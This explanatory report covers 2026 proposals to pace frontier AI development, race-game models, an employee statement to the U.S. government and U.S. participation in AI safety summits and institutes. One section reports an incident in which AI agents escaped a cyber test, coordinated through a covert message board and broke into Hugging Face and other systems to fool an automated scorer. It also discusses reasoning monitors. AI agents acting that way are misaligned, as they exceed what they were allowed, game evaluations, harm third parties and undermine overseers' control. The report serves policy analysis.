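# Requests for U.S. Support of International Efforts to Pace AI, and the U.S. Record in Multilateral AI Safety

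## Why no AI company or country wants to slow down alone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The main U.S. developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese developers have been closing the gap. During 2026, a growing number of people at the American companies argued that the world may need a way to limit how fast the models improve, and that no company or country will apply such a limit alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of these companies, attributes this reluctance to "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries.

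Progress at the frontier depends heavily on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Progress also depends on research, which includes devising training methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. In automated AI research, AI systems do this work. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each model helps build the next.

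The worry about the loop is largely about timing. Suppose that testing a new model for dangerous behaviour takes two months and building it takes eight. If each generation halves the time needed to build the next, build times fall to four months, then two, then one. The model built in one month is ready before testers have finished with its predecessor, which helped to build it. Security teams are also short of time, because they must defend against skills that did not exist when they designed their defences. The staff who supervise the research may understand less of it too, since AI systems can produce more code and results than people can read.

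Specialists disagree about how close AI research is to full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers expect full automation, followed by rapid acceleration and less human control, while others think programmers are using a better tool.

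### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote over 75 per cent of production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI did roughly three-quarters of the work in nearly 44 per cent of code changes there in April and in 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

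The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project, and choosing the question, waiting for chips to run the experiments and judging the results take the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its old time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to choose the question and judge the results, and the wait for chips would remain.

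Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. By then, Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

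The interview is less of a reversal than the headlines suggest. It came after several further releases, so the two accounts cover different periods. In the Arabic version of this Financial Times interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"; Morris, 2026), Kavukcuoglu also credits investments that the lab chose six or seven months earlier and denies that it became good overnight. He also had investors to reassure, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day the month before over its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a tracked index. But a steady trend in that index does not prove that AI contributed little, since AI may be what keeps progress steady if each advance is harder to find than the last.

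*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the much stronger claim that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The leaders of two frontier companies now say that this loop has begun, but the one company report with a measured trend shows no jump from it as of October.

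### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and attacked another company. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. It intended to keep each agent off the internet and separate from the others. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible.

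Two outside groups reconstructed the next few days: METR, which measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI systems can complete, and the safety organisation Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents facing impossible tasks turned an internal software store into a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

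METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early coverage had described a theft of test answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. Their reasoning logs show that they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the effort gained them nothing. A few agents wrote in their logs that the attack was unethical and did not take part.

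In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and some credentials. The agents had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

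Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that for about a week OpenAI did not know its agents had breached another firm. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not see what it meant.

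OpenAI then restricted access to the model mainly responsible, an internal research prototype. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

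People draw opposite lessons from the incident. OpenAI already had a monitor for such reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. By the company's own later analysis, the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Running the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT also cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this evidence, the incident can be seen as a lapse that OpenAI knows how to prevent. Amodei sees it as an example of what is coming. He fears that a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned (its behaviour just as far from what its developers intended) could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, though nobody has tested this forecast.

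The outside inquiry cannot settle the matter, because it was narrow. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher, Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it chose the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the planned remedies as outside their remit. On the safeguards and the remedies, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's word. On the breach, it also has Hugging Face's report of 29 July, which Forlini notes contains lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

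### Pausing, pacing, delaying a release and building the tools

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier development. OpenAI's pause in July covered only one company and one kind of training. The best-known proposal for a general pause is the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense at the time because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers would have needed to study. He compares it to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

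Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

Delaying a release is a much smaller step than slowing development, since it only keeps a finished model from the public. The Trump administration caused several such delays in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for some weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to put off the full launch of GPT-5.6. A developer can still use a withheld model to build the next one. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so no release rule would have applied to it.

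The July statement requests only the building of tools to measure progress, check what developers are doing, and bind everyone to the same rule at the same time. Building these tools would not by itself slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan after talking to many of the signatories that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later if the need arises.

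### A race between two players

A developer who believes that slower would be safer may still have good reason to race. Suppose two players, either companies or countries, each choose to pace or to race. If both pace, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because the world is more dangerous for both. A player who paces while the other races gets 1. Whether both players will keep pacing then depends on what a player gets by racing alone. The table shows one player's payoffs for two possible values of that number, and the other player's payoffs are symmetric.

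| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

When the payoff for racing alone is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets one point more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both paced. Proof that the rival is pacing does not help, because racing still gives the higher payoff. A deal has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing alone would be enough, because it would reduce that payoff from 4 to below 3. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 2 points.

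If the payoff for racing while the other side paces is 2.5, the same table becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. A player who expects the other to pace does best by pacing too, and players race only if they fear being left behind. Let *p* be the chance that the other side paces. The average payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for pacing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, for racing. Pacing is the better choice once *p* passes two-thirds, so reliable evidence that the other side is pacing is enough, even if it falls well short of certainty.

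Analysts disagree about which game describes AI competition. Axios presents the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between countries the same way. In that model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security. This result follows almost directly from the model's definition of security, which has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also concludes that, under the conditions it assumes, universal acceleration is the only stable outcome, even though everyone would prefer joint restraint. It adds that governments may see falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as distant and only possible.

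*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be so dangerous even to the winner that both states should prefer mutual restraint. In that case, restraint is so much better than racing that imperfect verification would be enough. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Pacing AI involves elements of both games.

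Some of the disagreement comes down to how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which two players each earn 2 per round if both play unsafe and 1 if both play safe. With no risk of disaster, both should race. Over a whole race, two safe players expect to earn 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk of disaster that unsafe play accumulates by the end. Joint caution is therefore better for both once *p* exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent, but racing remains tempting in every round.

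Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cover both camps with one model of two states, assuming that a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and consider losing control of AI bad but losing the race worse, both race. If they fear loss of control more, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and if they fear it enough, each will pause whatever the other does. In an intermediate case, the leader would rather pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for agreement is small but growing. They model a complete halt, which sets a state back more than pacing would, so states may agree to limit their speed under less strict conditions than the model requires for a pause.

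The players in this model respond to perceived danger, and the Hugging Face incident made loss of control easier for decision-makers to imagine. It also showed why a developer's own fear may not be enough, since much of the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test.

A government can change the payoffs for every company under its laws by forbidding racing or fining companies that do it. No authority can do this to the United States and China, so any penalties would have to come from the two countries themselves. American developers and officials fear that slowing down at home would give China the lead. Since nobody has measured the real payoffs, the cautious course is to design for the prisoner's dilemma, with an agreement that includes both inspection and penalties. Such an agreement would also work in an assurance game, whereas one with only inspection fails if racing alone really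 does have a payoff of 4.

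## What the researchers and companies asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, staff at the frontier companies published a roughly 150-word request to the U.S. government. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The drafters hedged almost every phrase.

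### The July statement clause by clause

The signatories begin with the premise that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They call the resulting speed-up hard to predict and claim only a "real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Google's later finding of no significant speed-up does not contradict this premise, which concerns what may happen next.

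Some signatories thought the acceleration had already begun. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a comment published with the signatures to *Pacing the Frontier*, Joseph wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up Anthropic's progress. Joseph gave no figure for the increase.

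The signatories then argue that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They leave open whether the need will arise, and even if it does, they want only the ability to slow down. They would use the time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, objected that "emerging risks" is ambiguous. A signatory may mean human extinction when a reader thinks of models that escape from tests. Soares would have preferred wording about an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints this critique in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likes that wording better but thinks the letter would have had many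 fewer signatures if it had used the word "stop". Mowshowitz believes the drafters were deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views of the danger could sign.

The signatories then assert that the world lacks "technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole frontier. They give no examples, but technical tools would presumably include ways to measure progress and check what a developer is training, and governance tools laws and agreements. The assertion holds up, because Washington's interventions that summer had delayed specific products from some American firms, but nobody had a way to slow every frontier developer at once.

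In one sentence, the signatories ask the U.S. government to "support an international effort" to build the missing tools. They do not ask the government to lead the effort, or ask anyone to use the tools once they exist.

The request is less clear about what the tools should slow. It refers to "the frontier of automated AI development", but the sentence about missing tools refers to "frontier-wide progress". The tools could therefore be meant to limit only the use of AI to do AI research, or all frontier development, including work that people do. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but noted that the idea of deliberate pacing needed much more clarity. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure that automated research was the right target, or the only one.

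A short preface presents the request as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. Soares took this as a pretence that the companies had matters under control. Mowshowitz took it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy. Mowshowitz's explanation is more convincing, given the addressee. However, monitoring releases misses the models that companies keep for themselves. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in a comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

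The statement leaves out most of what a government would need in order to act:

- any event or measurement that would trigger a slowdown;
- any threshold for which models or companies it would cover;
- a lead agency, a budget or a deadline;
- any mention of China, or of any country except the United States.

Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, also pointed out that the statement neither describes the interventions it has in mind nor offers evidence that would persuade lawmakers. Mowshowitz thinks trying to include these would have been a serious mistake. That argument holds for triggers and thresholds, which would have divided the signatories, but it is weaker for the statement's failure to name an agency or a budget, which few of them would have disputed. Without a named agency and budget, an administration could claim to support the effort while doing almost nothing.

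### Who signed

There were 1,134 signatories on the evening of publication, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count passed 1,200 the next day. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 in early August, and *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,386 names by 19 September. More than four-fifths of them had signed by the end of the first day.

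A copy of the list from 28 July shows where the first signatories worked. Anthropic had 533, or 47 per cent of the total, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The other 18 worked at smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, or at other large companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. In all, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing.

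Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, a researcher whose estimates Mowshowitz reprints, divided the number of signatures by each company's LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, in part because the Google signatures include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. Recruiters and sales staff signed as well as researchers.

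Senior scientists were much better represented. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's most senior signatory was Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer. Of the first twenty people listed on the website, only Dario Amodei was a chief executive.

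Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement the day it came out. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, the first frontier company to do so, according to Axios. OpenAI was more tentative, expecting that AI might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to help the U.S. government develop the tools to do so. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

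Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement, although such open letters usually put pressure on management. He had also raised the need for pacing with White House officials. The statement is therefore some evidence that at least two of the companies would work with a government programme if one existed, but only weak evidence of a revolt inside them.

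Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had each set out detailed views in the previous five weeks and that all three wanted frontier AI regulated soon. Hassabis had proposed an international standards body to help set protocols for new models, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had backed the idea.

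### What the signatories wanted

By the end of the first day, 70 signatories had added comments in a personal capacity. The comments are too few to show what the typical signatory believed, but they show that people who signed the same sentence disagreed considerably.

They disagreed most about whether the slowdown should start soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want either an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

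Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, thought deliberate pacing might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if designed badly. Song's evaluation work includes ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents escaped from. She saw that as a reason to research and test the tools before a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google signed for much the same reason, though he expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult.

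People at the AI companies also disagreed about who should move first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation immediately. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with domestic transparency about how companies train models and use them internally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wrote that the United States and China would be enough to begin with and that other countries could follow.

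China comes up often in the comments, although the statement never mentions it. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the greater threat was an arms race with China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown that it wanted to cooperate on safety and that the United States should accept. Some of these people would probably not have supported a statement that took a position on China.

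Several signatories also had reservations about the proposed measures. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Drago wanted to start early because mechanisms invented in a crisis are likely to be bad. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", citing opposition to regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favour, and distrust of what governments might do with the technology. In a comment added by September, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, supported the measures but warned that implementing them badly could make things worse.

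Schulman's main reason for signing was that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In an assurance game, more than a thousand signatures from rival firms should make each player somewhat more confident that the others will pace. But most signatories do not decide how fast their company trains models, and none of the main employers on the list is Chinese. In a prisoner's dilemma, the signatures would change nothing, because they do not make racing less profitable.

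### Earlier open letters

Four earlier appeals about the development of advanced AI differ from the July statement in whom they addressed and how much they asked for.

| Appeal | Addressee | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies, with governments to step in if they refused | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company paused |
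| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More political attention, but no obligations |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Governments | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do | No agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No ban |
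| July statement, 2026 | The U.S. government | Support for an international effort to build pacing tools | Same-day endorsement by OpenAI and Anthropic |

Company leaders have been more willing to sign statements that required nothing of them. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the pause letter, but Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. He launched xAI within months. Two months after the pause letter, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, as TIME reported. That one-sentence statement places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and proposes no restrictions.

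The two appeals of 2025 asked for much more. The red lines call, released during the annual meeting of the United Nations General Assembly, set governments a deadline. The superintelligence statement, from the Future of Life Institute, which had also written the pause letter, went further. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

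The July statement's demand is smaller than a pause or a ban, but more specific than a call to take a risk seriously. It places the first duty on a government, so a company could endorse it without changing its training schedule. That helps explain why so many senior people signed. It also limits what the signatures prove, because a company that supports creating a way to slow AI development has not yet shown that it would accept its use.

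### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay of about 3,800 words, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) notes that he wrote it in a personal capacity. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had signed the July statement.

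Amodei attributes the change of mind to the acceleration he has seen since the summer and to the Hugging Face incident. He rejects the idea that the incident was one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the breach had been its own.

In 2023, Amodei saw no use for extra time because the models were too weak to be worth studying. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers do not. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He also thinks the public needs time to debate how society should use the technology.

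This argument depends on how the companies use the time. A year of slower progress is worth little if they spend it preparing the next large training run. AI agents would make the year more valuable if they can speed up safety research. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes thought slowing down was pointless until seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. Slowing too much could deprive this research of better models. Amodei partly avoids this problem because his version of pacing lets training continue.

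His proposal has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
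3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others. Anthropic could start on the evaluators by itself because they need not slow it down. The evaluators would tell outsiders how carefully a company is working, which would help rivals decide whether to pace, but they would not limit its speed. That limit comes with democratic coordination. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver from the U.S. government for this step, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust rules. Constantin adds that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for one.

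Amodei signed both texts, but their requests differ. The employees wanted the option to slow down later, whereas Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" now. The employees addressed their request to Washington and called for an international effort from the outset. Amodei started with what one company can do, then turned to its competitors, and left agreement with rival governments for last. This approach is closer to Schulman's comment than to the statement Schulman signed.

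In the essay, Amodei also takes a side on a question the employees left open. He separates democratic from authoritarian countries, which would allow American companies and their allies to pace before China agrees to anything. He argues that a coordinated strategy would gain time without sacrificing the U.S. lead. That is plausible while the lead is large and the slowdown modest. But limiting only companies in democratic countries would shrink the lead unless something else held Chinese developers back, and signatories such as Moore had made it a condition that countries outside the deal gain no advantage.

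### How other company leaders replied

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Manton Reece's blog post, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, reproduces the reply. Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". In July, OpenAI had said that pacing would be needed at some point in the future. Less than seven weeks later, according to Gibson, Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing development.

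Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that U.S. companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He also backed shared standards and independent auditors, while insisting that pacing did not mean an end to innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He warned of losing control of powerful systems and of letting a few entities concentrate the power of AI. Pacing could lead to the second danger, as Drago had warned in July, because a few companies that agree on a common speed could also protect their position against newcomers.

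Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Google DeepMind's support was consistent with Hassabis's earlier position. In July, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had named him among the prominent leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

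These replies were easy to make, so the companies' later actions are better evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the safety organisation Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

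On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Altman responded within hours by proposing a different kind of limit, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). He wants to cap how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, and to raise the cap as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. Unlike pacing, such a cap would not limit how quickly companies advance until they reach it.

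## What the United States has done in multilateral AI safety bodies

The international effort that the July signatories want Washington to support could build on existing forums where governments discuss the dangers of advanced AI. None of these forums has the power to limit how fast anyone develops AI. The United States helped found most of them under President Biden. Under President Trump, it has stayed in the one that works on measurement but pulled back from several that work on policy.

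### The summits

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the first international declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the danger together, but accepted no enforceable duties. Around the time of the summit, the United States and Britain each created an AI safety institute, a government office that tests models. In April 2024, they agreed to develop tests together. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the two institutes planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

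The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to addressing pacing. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The European Union and ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. A pacing agreement would need such thresholds to define when its limits take effect.

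Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, also launched a network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit. She argued that democratic nations must write the "rules of the road" for AI, as the auditing company BABL AI reported in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit*.

The thresholds were never produced. At the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term, Vice-President J.D. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was left out of the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

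Vance's speech is better evidence of the change in U.S. policy than the refusal to sign the Paris statement, though people often cite the refusal as the moment Washington left AI safety diplomacy. The statement dealt mainly with access, sustainability and inclusion, and the British government complained that it did too little on national security. A government worried about catastrophic risk could have declined to sign it for that reason alone.

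The United States did sign the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It was one of more than 80 countries, again including China, to endorse the declaration's voluntary commitments, most of which were about spreading the benefits of AI. The administration still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and head of the U.S. delegation, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

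The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The United States was one of 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. It declined to back the second, in February 2026, though about 30 other countries and international organisations did. According to Bengio, U.S. officials had commented on earlier drafts. The report recommends no particular policy, and backing it would not have obliged the United States to do anything. This refusal is more worrying for pacing than the one in Paris, because countries that cannot endorse the same description of the risks will find it harder to agree on when to slow down.

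### The network of AI safety institutes

The United States put most of its effort into the network that Raimondo had announced in Seoul. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the United States became its first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom; China is not a member.

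The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. They can compare methods and publish advice, but they cannot order a company to submit a model or delay one. At the launch they agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be reproducible and transparent, and they announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The U.S. share was $3.8 million, according to a fact sheet on the launch (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the U.S. institute. The U.S. money was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025.

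The network has published reports on three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes what each institute did in those exercises and finds that the U.S. role shrank each time.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | Models | U.S. role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | Co-led; ran tests |
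| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Safety in ten languages; cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Minor input on the cybersecurity analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | Two unnamed models in the leak and fraud tests | None |

The first exercise was a trial run in which three teams gave the same openly available model the same public tests to see whether they would get the same scores. They knew the tests were too easy to rank the best models. Their results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code, read each other's transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. Once they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per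 cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

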